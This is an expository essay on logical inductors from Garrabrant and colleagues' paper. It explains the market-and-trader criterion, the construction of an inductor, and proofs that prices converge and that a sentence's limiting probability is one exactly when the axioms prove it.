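# Logical inductors in the limit: which sentences reach probability one, with and without conditions

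## How a logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences

A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises those probabilities day by day as proofs come in. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a single criterion for such a procedure, constructs one that satisfies it, and derives many properties from the criterion alone. One of these is that the probability of each sentence converges to a limit. Without conditions, that limit is one exactly when the sentence is provable. This theorem and the more delicate case of a condition that the axioms disprove both rest on the definitions that follow.

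### Doubt about what is already fixed

Ordinary probability theory works well for a coin that someone has tossed out of sight, but badly for the 87,653rd digit of π. The definition of π fixes that digit, yet a person who has not calculated it would sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 near one in ten. This is logical uncertainty, meaning doubt that further thinking could remove without any new observation of the world.

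If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose φ is true. In logic, an implication holds whenever its conclusion does, so "1+1=2" implies φ. Anyone who obeys this law of probability must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. Either way, they cannot give φ a probability of one in ten, even if they haven't computed the digit. The statistician I. J. Good had seen this problem by 1950.

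An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and gives the axioms probability one. By a theorem that Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, every coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over models of the axioms, which are structures in which all the axioms hold. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure which of several models is the "true" system of whole numbers. But a provable sentence holds in every model, so a coherent reasoner must give it probability one. Since arithmetic can prove what each digit of π is, a coherent reasoner can't be unsure about any of the digits.

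The classic defence of the probability laws, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. This standard is too strict for mathematical sentences, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner has not yet worked out, so only a reasoner who knows every logical fact is safe. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a reasoner might suspend the law about implications until someone proves the implication, but this does not specify which probabilities to hold in the meantime.

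Garrabrant and his co-authors restrict the bookmaker to betting strategies that a computer can work out quickly. A set of beliefs counts as unreasonable only if one of these strategies wins without limit while risking a limited sum. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, presents this as a weakened form of the Dutch book argument.

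### What axioms can and cannot settle

From here on, Γ is a fixed theory, meaning a set of axioms that a computer can list one after another. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A sentence is provable if Γ proves it, refutable if Γ proves its negation, and independent if Γ proves neither. PA proves "1+1=2" and refutes "1+1=3". We assume Γ is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, which would make this classification useless.

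Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, of 1931, states that any consistent theory of this kind that is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some sentence independent. Gödel's own proof needed slightly more than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. The proof uses a sentence G that is true exactly when Γ does not prove G. If Γ proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation whose result Γ can prove. The statement that a proof of G exists is equivalent to the negation of G, so Γ would be inconsistent. A consistent Γ therefore does not prove G, and G is true.

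The second incompleteness theorem gives a more natural example. If we code each proof as a number, we can express the consistency of Γ as the arithmetic sentence "no number codes a proof of 0=1 from Γ". Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA proves only truths about the whole numbers, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then PA cannot refute its own consistency either, so the consistency of PA is independent of PA.

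A computer can list the provable sentences by trying all possible proofs in order of length, but no program can determine, for every sentence not yet listed, whether it will ever appear.

### Days, plausible worlds and prices

The formal set-up first models the arrival of proofs with a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2, D_3, ..., in which each set includes the one before. D_n contains what the process has proved by the end of day n, where a "day" is a step in the sequence. In Garrabrant and colleagues' standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. For a theory Γ, they require the process to be complete, meaning that in the long run it rules out exactly the truth assignments that Γ rules out.

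A world here is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences of the language. A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in D_n true.

Those rules are deliberately weak. They cover only how connectives join sentences, and they treat a bare equation, or a sentence that begins "there is a number such that", as a unit with no inner structure. Early on, a plausible world may make "1+1=3" true, or make the 87,653rd digit of π both a 7 and an 8, because the contradiction doesn't follow from the connectives alone. Such worlds are ruled out only once D_n contains sentences that exclude them. The weak rules let a computer check whether a truth assignment to finitely many sentences is plausible on a given day, whereas no computer can check in general whether the assignment is consistent with Γ.

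The probabilities are prices in a market. A market is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, ..., each of which gives every sentence a fraction between 0 and 1. P_n(φ) is the price in dollars, on day n, of a share in φ, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A price of 75 cents is a probability of 75%. The market is like a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, where a reasoner fills in one column daily.

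### Traders and exploitation

A trader, despite the name, is a formula for buying and selling. For each day n it specifies a strategy, which lists finitely many sentences φ_1, …, φ_k and, for each of them, a number of shares ξ_i. That number need not be constant: it can depend on the market's prices up to and including day n. A negative number means a sale. Every purchase and sale takes place at the day's price, so the strategy has the form

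T_n = ξ_1 · (φ_1 − P_n(φ_1)) + … + ξ_k · (φ_k − P_n(φ_k)),

where each bracket stands for one share of the sentence less its cost.

Suppose that on some day "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader who understands arithmetic and is somewhat sceptical of conjectures might buy four shares of the first, sell three of the second and sell one of the third. The trade costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. If 1+1=2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader gains 53 cents. If 1+1=2 and the conjecture is false, the trader gains $1.53. Until 1+1=2 is proved, a world in which 1+1≠2 and the conjecture is true is also plausible, and in that world the trader loses $6.47.

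A trader is efficiently computable if a computer can write out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The polynomial limit is a convenience and, according to the shorter 2017 account, is not crucial to the definition. A tighter limit on traders would give cruder inductors that run faster.

*Logical Induction* then defines when a trader exploits a market (Definition 3.5.1). A trader's net worth on day n in a given world is the total value, in that world, of all its trades through day n. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day n and every world plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. This means that its losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its gains have no such limit. The gains need not occur in every plausible world, as long as for any given amount, the trader's net worth exceeds it in some plausible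 world on some day.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion (Definition 3.0.1), relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor, and it is a logical inductor over Γ if the deductive process is complete for Γ.

To illustrate the definition, suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share each day. Garrabrant and colleagues write t for the day the sentence enters the deductive process. If t = 100, the trader's position develops as follows.

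| Day | Paid so far | Net worth where 1+1=2 | Net worth where 1+1≠2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 99 | $49.50 | +$49.50 | −$49.50 |
| 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | no plausible world left |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | +$500.00 | no plausible world left |

The trader's worst valuation is −$49.50, on the day before the proof. From day 100, every plausible world makes the sentence true, and the trader's worth rises by 50 cents a day without limit. The market therefore fails the criterion. A later t would make the worst loss larger but still finite, since every provable sentence eventually enters the process or follows from its contents by the rules for connectives.

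A trader can also gain from sentences that no proof will ever settle. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ alone. Both are then independent, because a refutation of either one, together with "φ or ψ", would yield a proof of the other. If a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" is in the deductive process, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, a gain of at least $5, although which shares have value may always differ between worlds. If the prices stay the same and the trader keeps buying, it exploits the market in the same sense as before, with bounded risk and unlimited gain.

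That second example shows why the criterion requires more than tracking which sentences have been proved. A trivial scheme gives probability one, in the limit, to exactly the provable sentences: it starts every sentence at zero and moves it to one when its proof appears. Under this scheme, the Gödel sentence G and its negation both stay at zero, so a trader can take one share of each every day for free. Exactly one of the two is true in any plausible world, so each pair is worth $1, and by day n the trader has gained n dollars without any risk. The scheme fails the criterion because its prices for an independent sentence and its negation sum to zero instead of one.

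### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

The number of shares in a trader's strategy must also be a continuous function of the prices, so that a small enough change in price produces only a small change in the order. Garrabrant and colleagues ensure this by allowing only formulas built from prices and fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a form of division in which the divisor is never below one. Without the continuity requirement, no logical inductor could exist for a theory that can describe computations.

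For each day n, Gödel's diagonal lemma yields a sentence χ_n that is true exactly when its own price that day, P_n(χ_n), is below 50 cents. Consider a trader who buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. At a price of 30 cents, the sentence is true, so the trader gains 70 cents by buying a share worth a dollar. At 80 cents, the sentence is false, so the trader gains 80 cents by selling a worthless share. At exactly 50 cents, the sentence is also false, and the trader gains 50 cents. The trader therefore gains at least 50 cents at any price. A trader who made one such bet at a time, and waited for the deductive process to settle it before making the next, would exploit any market.

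The trader's abrupt switch at 50 cents makes this possible. A continuous trader has to pass through the values in between. In a comment under Yuan's essay, Oscar Cunningham describes the requirement as interpolating between a bet for and a bet against over some small interval. Suppose the trader buys one share at any price up to 49 cents, sells one share at any price from 51 cents, and changes its order linearly between the two. At 50 cents its order is zero, so it gains nothing even though the sentence is false at that price. Garrabrant and his co-authors describe the continuity condition as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices, meaning that every trader has some margin of error within which its behaviour hardly changes.

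Logical inductors eventually price these sentences near the threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if 50 cents is replaced by any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1, the price of the day-n sentence χ_n on day n tends to p as n grows. They compare this to a person whose friend has a high-precision brain scanner and asks how likely the person thinks this claim is: "at ten tomorrow morning you will give this claim a probability below 80%". Growing more confident in the claim tends to make it false and growing less confident tends to make it true, which pushes the person's belief so close to 80% that nobody can guess which side the scanner will report. The limit p describes the prices of a sequence of different sentences, each taken on its own day. Any single χ_n can later be proved or refuted by computing its day-n price, so its price on later days tends to one if it is provable and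 to zero if it is refutable.

### Building a market that no efficient trader exploits

Section 5 of *Logical Induction* constructs a market that satisfies the criterion. The construction starts with a much easier task, which is to set prices that limit how much one known trader can gain from a single day's trades.

Suppose we take the trader's strategy for day n and adjust a list of prices as follows. We add to the price of each sentence in the strategy the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtract the number the trader would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous and turns one list of prices between 0 and 1 into another, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. In such a list, any sentence the trader still wants to buy must already cost $1, and any sentence the trader still wants to sell must already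 cost $0, since otherwise the adjustment would have changed its price. A share is always worth between $0 and $1, so the trader gains nothing that day, in any world.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. The search always succeeds because lists close enough to the fixed point meet this limit. Each check is finite because the strategy involves only finitely many sentences. Over all days, the gains add up to less than one dollar. If the trader buys "1+1=2" every day, the search on day 10 could stop at any price from about 99.9 cents upwards.

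A trader who bought "1+1=3" every day would drive its price up in the same way, so matching prices to trades does not take truth into account. The second component, which the paper calls Budgeter, does. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and scales down the trader's orders wherever they could lose more than the budget in some plausible world. If the trader's own trades have already lost the whole budget in such a world, Budgeter sets the orders to zero. A trader whose losses never reach b trades exactly as before. Once the deductive process has refuted "1+1=3", its shares are worthless in every plausible world, so a trader who keeps buying them at a substantial price soon runs out of money and no longer influences prices. Budgeter is the only part of the construction that uses the deductive process.

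The third component pools all the traders into one. A computer cannot tell in general which programs run in polynomial time, but it can list every pair of a program and a polynomial, run each program within the time limit its polynomial sets, and substitute "no trade" if the program does not output a valid strategy in time. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list. The pooled trader, called TradingFirm in the paper, brings in the k-th trader on day k. It combines the traders at every whole-number budget b, giving the k-th trader with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). This sum over budgets is infinite, but on any given day, budgets above some size do not affect the trades. The terms for those budgets differ only in weight, so a computer can sum them with a formula.

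The weights ensure that if any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the pool does too. With a large enough budget, such a trader would trade unhindered, and the pool would hold a fixed positive fraction of the trader's unlimited gains. The budgets and shrinking weights limit the other members' combined losses to $2, so the pool's gains would still be unlimited.

In the final step, the algorithm computes the pooled trader's strategy each day from the previous days' prices, then searches for prices for that day that limit the strategy's gains. The pooled trader gains less than $1 in total, in every world, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficiently computable trader does. This proves that every deductive process has a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the logical induction criterion, with only finitely many prices above zero on any one day (Theorem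 3.6.1). So every theory with a computable list of axioms, including PA, has a computable logical inductor.

The algorithm searches by brute force for prices to set against a growing set of trading strategies, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The criterion does not limit how long the price of a particular sentence takes to converge, and the time a theorem's price takes to come near one can exceed any computable bound. There is also more than one logical inductor. The order in which the pool lists its traders affects their weights and therefore the prices, and two inductors over PA can assign different probabilities to the same independent sentence in the limit. The properties that Garrabrant and his co-authors go on to prove follow from the criterion alone, so they hold for every market that satisfies it.

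## Why prices converge and every theorem reaches probability one

A logical inductor may change the price of a sentence every day, and the criterion does not explicitly require these changes to die down. Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless prove that for every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) approaches a single value, written P∞(φ), as n grows (Theorem 4.1.1, Convergence). The theorem covers provable, refutable and independent sentences. The proof shows that a trader could make unlimited profit from any price that failed to converge.

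### Profiting from a price that never settles

Suppose the price of φ does not converge. Because prices stay between 0 and 1, there must be a number p and a margin ε > 0 such that the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others. A trader can repeatedly buy one share when the price is below p − ε and sell it when the price is above p + ε, earning more than 2ε each time.

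If p = 50 cents and ε = 10 cents, the trader buys below 40 cents and sells above 60. A possible run looks like this.

| Day | Price of φ | Trade | Cash, and net worth if φ is false | Net worth if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35¢ | buy one share | −$0.35 | +$0.65 |
| 3 | 65¢ | sell it | +$0.30 | +$0.30 |
| 5 | 38¢ | buy one share | −$0.08 | +$0.92 |
| 6 | 62¢ | sell it | +$0.54 | +$0.54 |
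| 20 | 39¢ | buy one share | +$0.15 | +$1.15 |
| 31 | 61¢ | sell it | +$0.76 | +$0.76 |

The trader never owns more than one share and never pays more than 40 cents for it, so its net worth never falls below −40 cents in any world. After k rounds it has at least 20k cents in cash, whether φ is true or false. The criterion forbids this combination of bounded risk and unbounded gains.

A trader's order can depend on the current day's price, and this trader only has to compare that price with two fixed numbers. It doesn't have to predict when the next peak will come or how high it will be.

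If a price oscillates forever, some efficiently computable trader uses the right p and ε. The proof requires only that this trader exists, because the criterion rules out exploitation by every efficiently computable trader, including those nobody could pick out in advance. Nobody watching the market could be sure of having found the right p and ε, since no finite record of prices shows that a price will keep oscillating.

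The trader's profit comes entirely from buying and selling, so the price of φ can't oscillate forever even if Γ never proves or disproves φ.

### The continuous version

The trader above switches abruptly from doing nothing to buying a whole share, and the definition of a trader does not allow that. The full proof, in Section 6.1 of *Logical Induction*, smooths the switch with what Garrabrant and colleagues call a continuous threshold indicator (Definition 4.3.2). Written Ind_δ(x > y), it equals 0 when x is at most y and 1 when x is more than y + δ, and it rises in a straight line in between. Ind_δ(x < y) is its mirror image. If H_{n−1} is the number of shares the trader owns at the end of day n − 1, then its order on day n is

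(1 − H_{n−1}) · Ind_{ε/2}(P_n(φ) < p − ε/2) − H_{n−1} · Ind_{ε/2}(P_n(φ) > p + ε/2).

With p = 50 cents and ε = 10 cents, the trader does nothing at prices from 45 to 55 cents. At 42.5 cents it buys half of what it still needs to own one full share, and at 40 cents or less it buys all of it. Between 55 and 60 cents it sells in the same gradual way.

The factors 1 − H_{n−1} and H_{n−1} keep the trader's holding between zero and one share. Without this cap, a trader that bought on every cheap day could, over successive runs of cheap days, buy and then sell 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, and so on. Buying at 40 cents and selling at 60 cents, it would profit on every batch. But in worlds where φ is false, its net worth would be −$378 after paying for the batch of 1,000 and −$3,778 after paying for a batch of 10,000. Its possible losses would be unbounded, so it would not count as exploiting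 the market.

The accounting for the capped trader is short. Let T_i be the number of shares it buys on day i, with a negative number for a sale. Its cash after day n is minus the sum of T_i · P_i(φ) over all days i up to n. Because the T_i add up to the current holding H_n, we can rewrite this as

cash = Σ T_i · (p − P_i(φ)) − p · H_n.

The trader buys only below p − ε/2 and sells only above p + ε/2, so each term of the sum is at least |T_i| · ε/2. Since H_n is at most one,

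cash ≥ −p + (ε/2) · Σ |T_i|.

The trader's holding reaches exactly one share whenever the price drops below p − ε and returns to zero whenever the price exceeds p + ε. Both happen infinitely often, so the total volume of trade, Σ |T_i|, grows without limit, and the trader's cash grows with it. The value of a share is never negative, so the trader's net worth is at least its cash in every world. In the example, buying and selling gradually reduces the guaranteed profit per round to 10 cents, from the 20 cents it would earn by trading all at once.

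The trader must also be efficiently computable. Its formula for day n includes the formulas for every earlier day, because the current holding depends on them. The full formula consists of n copies of the same few equations, so a computer can write it out in time polynomial in n.

### The traders behind the laws of probability

Convergence alone leaves open what the limits are. Theorem 4.1.2 (Limit Coherence) fills this in: P∞ is coherent. The proof relies on a result that Gaifman published in 1964, by which it is enough to check three conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

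- If Γ proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If Γ proves the negation of φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

Suppose one of these conditions fails by more than some margin ε. Because the prices converge, the daily prices also fail it by more than ε from some day on. Because the deductive process is complete for Γ, the theorem in question holds in every plausible world from some day on. Let s be the later of these two days. A trader who waits until s and then places the same simple order every day will exploit the market.

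| Error in the prices after day s | Daily order | Value of the day's shares in every plausible world | Daily gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provable φ costs less than 1 − ε | Buy one φ | $1 | More than ε |
| A refutable φ costs more than ε | Sell one φ | $0 | More than ε |
| "φ or ψ" costs less than φ and ψ together, by more than ε | Buy one "φ or ψ", sell one φ and one ψ | $0 | More than ε |
| "φ or ψ" costs more than φ and ψ together, by more than ε | Sell one "φ or ψ", buy one φ and one ψ | $0 | More than ε |

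Like p and ε in the convergence proof, the day s is a constant in the trader's program that nobody has to be able to find. The size of the order doesn't depend on prices, so it meets the continuity requirement.

Suppose φ and ψ are mutually exclusive, and φ costs 30 cents, ψ 45 cents and "φ or ψ" 60 cents. The trader buys a share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and sells one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 75 cents, which leaves it 15 cents ahead. If neither sentence is true, all the shares are worthless and it keeps the 15 cents. If exactly one is true, it owns a share worth $1 and owes $1, so it still keeps the 15 cents. No plausible world makes both true. The trader doesn't need to predict whether φ or ψ is true, and both may be independent of Γ.

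For theorems, this is the trader that bought "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents. It would also exploit a market where the price settled at 97 cents, though more slowly, so the price must converge to one.

Other laws of probability follow from the three conditions. "φ or not φ" is a theorem, and φ and "not φ" exclude each other, so P∞(φ) and P∞(not φ) add up to one. If Γ proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so P∞(φ) + 1 − P∞(ψ) is at most one, and P∞(φ) is at most P∞(ψ). Let PA* be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. If PA* is consistent then so is PA, because any contradiction PA proves, PA* proves too. An inductor over PA must therefore give the consistency of PA at least as high a limiting probability as the consistency of PA*, even though PA (if it proves only truths) can neither prove nor disprove either statement.

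*Market Logic I*, an essay on a related market model, argues that logical induction provides no evidence for classical probability, because the framework assumes classical logic from the start. An earlier draft of the essay's own rules would also have built in classical logic, by letting traders exchange equal amounts of S and "not S" for cash. With S at 50 cents and "not S" at 45, a trader could buy a fifth of a share of each for 19 cents and exchange them for 20. Such trades would push the two prices towards a total of one dollar.

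The objection is right that the classical laws come from the definition of plausible worlds, which must obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The traders in the table profit only because their shares get their values from those worlds. Theorem 4.1.2 therefore gives no argument for classical logic to someone who doubts it. It shows that a computable procedure approaches beliefs that respect every consequence of its axioms, even though it never finishes deriving those consequences.

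Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm, published by Abram Demski in 2012, is also coherent in the limit. A reasoner can be coherent in the limit and still have terrible beliefs along the way. For example, it could give 100% both to "this program outputs 0" and to "this program outputs 1" until the day it finished running the program, and only then correct itself. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of logical inductors is how early their beliefs become reasonable, often well before a proof is found.

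### What the limiting probabilities describe

A completion of Γ is a consistent theory that contains Γ and proves or disproves every sentence of the language. Theorem 4.1.2 shows that P∞ defines a probability measure over completions, where the probability of φ is the total weight of the completions in which φ is true. This requires Γ to include the axioms of first-order logic, as PA does. Otherwise the measure is over the truth assignments consistent with Γ under the rules for connectives alone. Each completion is the set of sentences true in some model of Γ, so the measure over completions is the distribution over models that Gaifman's theorem describes.

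An independent sentence is true in some completions and false in others. If an inductor over PA converges to 80% for the consistency of PA, the completions that contain this sentence have a total weight of 80%, and those that contain its negation have the other 20%. PA does not determine this figure, and another inductor could converge to a different one and be just as coherent.

A coherent measure can still give independent sentences probability zero or one. For example, one that puts all its weight on a single completion satisfies all three of Gaifman's conditions and does this for every independent sentence. So Theorem 4.1.2 shows that every theorem reaches probability one, but proving that only theorems do requires another trader.

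Some coherent measures are not the limit of any logical inductor. Sam Eisenstat, in *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, asked whether a mixture of two limits, say 30% of one and 70% of another, is always a limit too. The answer in the same thread, from a conversation with "Scott and Michael Dennis", is no. Logical inductors are computable and there are only countably many programs, so there are only countably many limits. Two different limits can be mixed in uncountably many proportions, so most of these mixtures are not limits. The thread leaves open whether a mixture in computable proportions is always a limit.

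### Why no program can compute the limit

A computer can calculate P_n(φ) for any given day n and sentence φ, so it can print an endless series of approximations to P∞(φ). But if Γ can represent computations, as PA can, there is no program that takes a sentence φ and a desired accuracy and returns P∞(φ) to that accuracy. This follows from Theorem 4.1.2.

Suppose a program A halts on every sentence φ and returns a number within ¼ of P∞(φ). By Gödel's diagonal lemma, there is a sentence χ that Γ proves equivalent to "the output of A on χ is less than ½". Since A halts on χ, the steps of its calculation can be turned into a proof in Γ of what it outputs, so Γ either proves or refutes χ.

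- If the output is less than ½, then Γ proves χ, and P∞(χ) = 1. But then the output should have been at least ¾.
- If the output is ½ or more, then Γ refutes χ, and P∞(χ) = 0. But then the output should have been at most ¼.

A fails in either case, so it cannot exist. This argument does not apply to the daily prices, because later prices can correct earlier ones. But the inductor cannot provide a general way to tell when a price is close to its final value.

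### Announcing the limit from the first day

The limit P∞ obeys all the laws of probability and gives every theorem probability one, but a reasoner who announced P∞ unchanged every day from day one would not satisfy the logical induction criterion. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by a researcher who posts as Diffractor, shows that an efficiently computable trader exploits this reasoner. The reasoner would not be computable and so would not be a market in the formal sense, but the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices.

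The argument uses a binary tree of sentences about an infinite string of zeros and ones about which Γ proves nothing. Level m of the tree contains 2^m sentences, one for each possible sequence of the first m digits. In each plausible world, exactly one sentence at each level is true. Each day the trader sells everything it owns and spends one dollar on the next sentence in the tree. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back before spending it again, and its net worth never falls below −$1.

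Since P∞ is coherent, the 2^m prices at level m add up to one, so at least one of them is no higher than 2^(−m). Level 10, for example, has 1,024 sentences. When the trader reaches the cheapest of them, between day 1,023 and day 2,046, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares. In a plausible world where that sentence is true, the trader is then worth at least $1,023. At level 20, the figure is above a million dollars. The trader's plausible net worth is bounded below but not above, so it exploits the constant prices.

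An order for one dollar's worth of shares is not continuous when the price can be close to zero. At level m, the trader can instead order 2^m / max(1, 2^m · p) shares, where p is the price. This order costs at most a dollar, buys 2^m shares of any sentence priced at 2^(−m) or less, and uses only the operations that the definition allows.

The original post builds its tree for PA from statements about consistency. A commenter noticed that some branches of this tree are impossible, because the consistency of PA* implies the consistency of PA. The cheapest sentence on a level might therefore be refutable, which would make shares in it worthless. The commenter suggests fixing the argument by using self-referential sentences instead, constructed so that every combination of truth values remains possible, and this fix works.

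This trader can't exploit a real inductor because the inductor's prices move. A dollar's worth of a sentence bought today may sell for only 60 cents tomorrow, so a trader who buys another dollar's worth every day has no limit on its losses. The result therefore doesn't affect Theorems 4.1.1 and 4.1.2. It shows that the criterion requires prices to move on the way to their limits, in ways that the final probabilities alone don't require.

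Diffractor took this as a sign that the criterion is too strong. The trader is rich only in worlds to which P∞ gives less and less weight. Always following the cheaper branch of the tree leads to a single world in which the trader's worth has no upper limit, but that world has probability zero. Even there, the trader is worth −$1 on most days, with rare spikes when it holds the right sentence. The post proposes two ways to relax the definition of exploitation. One would count unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require the trader's worth to tend to infinity, instead of spiking and falling back.

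The commenter who corrected the tree also argued that a trader could exploit constant prices even if its worth had to grow steadily. The trader could look for sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … such that the first n are jointly true with probability at most 2^(−n). For every n, it would then spend 2^(−n) dollars on that joint claim. It would spend at most one dollar in total, and each purchase would bring it at least one share. If all the sentences were true together, its worth would grow without limit and never fall back. If a joint claim turned out to be too expensive, the trader could sell it, and every later claim built on it, at the price it paid and choose a different sentence. The commenter only sketched this argument and did not work out the details of continuity, but expected them to be routine.

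At least one reader gave up on logical induction because of the constant-price result. In a later online discussion, a researcher called the result puzzling but far from damning, and described a weaker criterion that counts a trader's gains only if the trader actually makes the money. Some constant prices satisfy this criterion, and the limit of a logical inductor can be one of them.

The same researcher reported a theorem, mostly the work of Sam Eisenstat, that limits how much the weakening would change. It concerns general rules that set prices from whatever a deductive process has proved so far. According to the theorem, any such rule that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. The weaker criterion would then admit new cases only among prices tailored to one particular process. P∞ announced on day one is such a case, because it already reflects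 everything the process will ever prove. This would answer Diffractor's complaint rather well, but the theorem is unpublished. The researcher stated it from memory, said it might need further technical assumptions, and later confirmed that no write-up existed.

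## Why no unprovable sentence reaches probability one

Limit coherence forces the price of every theorem to one, but it would also let an inductor become certain of a sentence that Γ can neither prove nor refute. Theorem 4.6.2 (Non-Dogmatism) excludes this:

- If Γ does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1.
- If Γ does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove it with a trader who keeps buying an ever cheaper sentence while spending no more than a dollar.

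### One share at each halving of the price

Suppose Γ does not refute φ, but the price of φ tends to zero. The trader starts with $1. It sets aside 50 cents for one share of φ, which it buys when the price is below 1/2. It sets aside 25 cents for a second share, which it buys when the price is below 1/4, and so on, halving the budget and the threshold for each further share. The price eventually falls below each threshold, so the trader eventually makes every purchase.

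| Day | Price of φ | Shares owned | Paid so far | Net worth if φ is false | Net worth if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48¢ | 1 | $0.48 | −$0.48 | +$0.52 |
| 7 | 20¢ | 2 | $0.68 | −$0.68 | +$1.32 |
| 30 | 12¢ | 3 | $0.80 | −$0.80 | +$2.20 |
| 400 | 6¢ | 4 | $0.86 | −$0.86 | +$3.14 |
| 9,000 | 3¢ | 5 | $0.89 | −$0.89 | +$4.11 |

The budgets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … add up to one, so the trader loses at most $1 in any world. After m purchases it owns m shares. In a world where φ is true, these are worth m dollars, so the trader is more than m − 1 dollars ahead.

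Since Γ does not refute φ, at least one world consistent with Γ makes φ true. A deductive process that is complete for Γ never rules that world out, so it is always plausible. The trader's plausible net worth therefore stays above −$1 and has no upper limit, which means the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor cannot be exploited in this way, so the price of φ cannot tend to zero. Since the price converges, its limit is above zero.

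If Γ did refute φ, the same trader would fail to exploit the market. It would own only finitely many shares when the refutation appeared, and from then on they would be worth nothing in every plausible world. The trader would have lost at most a dollar, and the price could fall to zero.

The traders in the convergence and coherence proofs end up ahead in every plausible world, but this trader is ahead only in worlds where φ is true. If φ is independent, no proof will ever show that the trader's shares pay out, so it never receives any cash. The proof works only because the definition of exploitation doesn't require gains in every plausible world.

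As before, a legitimate trader has to replace each abrupt purchase with a gradual one. The full proof, in Section 6.3 of *Logical Induction*, uses a helper function for each k so that the trader still ends up with one share bought at a price of at most 2^(−k). A rule like the one in the convergence proof is enough. If B_k is the fraction of the k-th share that the trader already owns, it can order

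(1 − B_k) · Ind_δ(P_n(φ) < 2^(−k)), with δ = 2^(−k−1),

on day n. For the first share, this means buying nothing at 50 cents or more, half of whatever is still missing at 37.5 cents, and all of it at 25 cents or less. The trader considers only the first n shares on day n, so a computer can write out its formula in time polynomial in n.

### The limit is one exactly for theorems

Applying this argument to the negation of φ shows that no unprovable sentence reaches probability one. Suppose Γ does not prove φ. Then Γ does not refute "not φ", because a refutation of "not φ" would be a proof of "not not φ", from which φ follows. So P∞(not φ) is above zero. By coherence, P∞(φ) and P∞(not φ) add to one, so P∞(φ) is below one.

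We can also show this directly with a trader that sells φ as its price climbs. When the trader sells a share for 99 cents, it owes $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so it risks one cent to gain 99. If it sells one share above 50 cents, one above 75 cents, one above 87.5 cents and so on, its total risk is again at most $1, but its gains in worlds where φ is false have no limit.

Together with limit coherence, which covers the theorems, this gives the central result:

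**P∞(φ) = 1 if and only if Γ proves φ.**

Likewise, P∞(φ) = 0 if and only if Γ refutes φ. The limit lies strictly between zero and one exactly when φ is independent.

Besides the logical induction criterion itself, the result needs the following assumptions.

- **Γ is consistent.** If Γ is inconsistent, the deductive process eventually contains a contradiction and leaves no plausible world. From that day on there is no world in which to value a trader's holdings, so no trader can exploit any market. A market that prices every sentence at 50 cents forever would then satisfy the criterion, even though Γ proves every sentence.
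- **A computer can list the axioms of Γ.** Otherwise no deductive process could be complete for Γ, since a deductive process is computable by definition. No program can list all the true sentences about whole numbers, for example, so there is no logical inductor over that theory.
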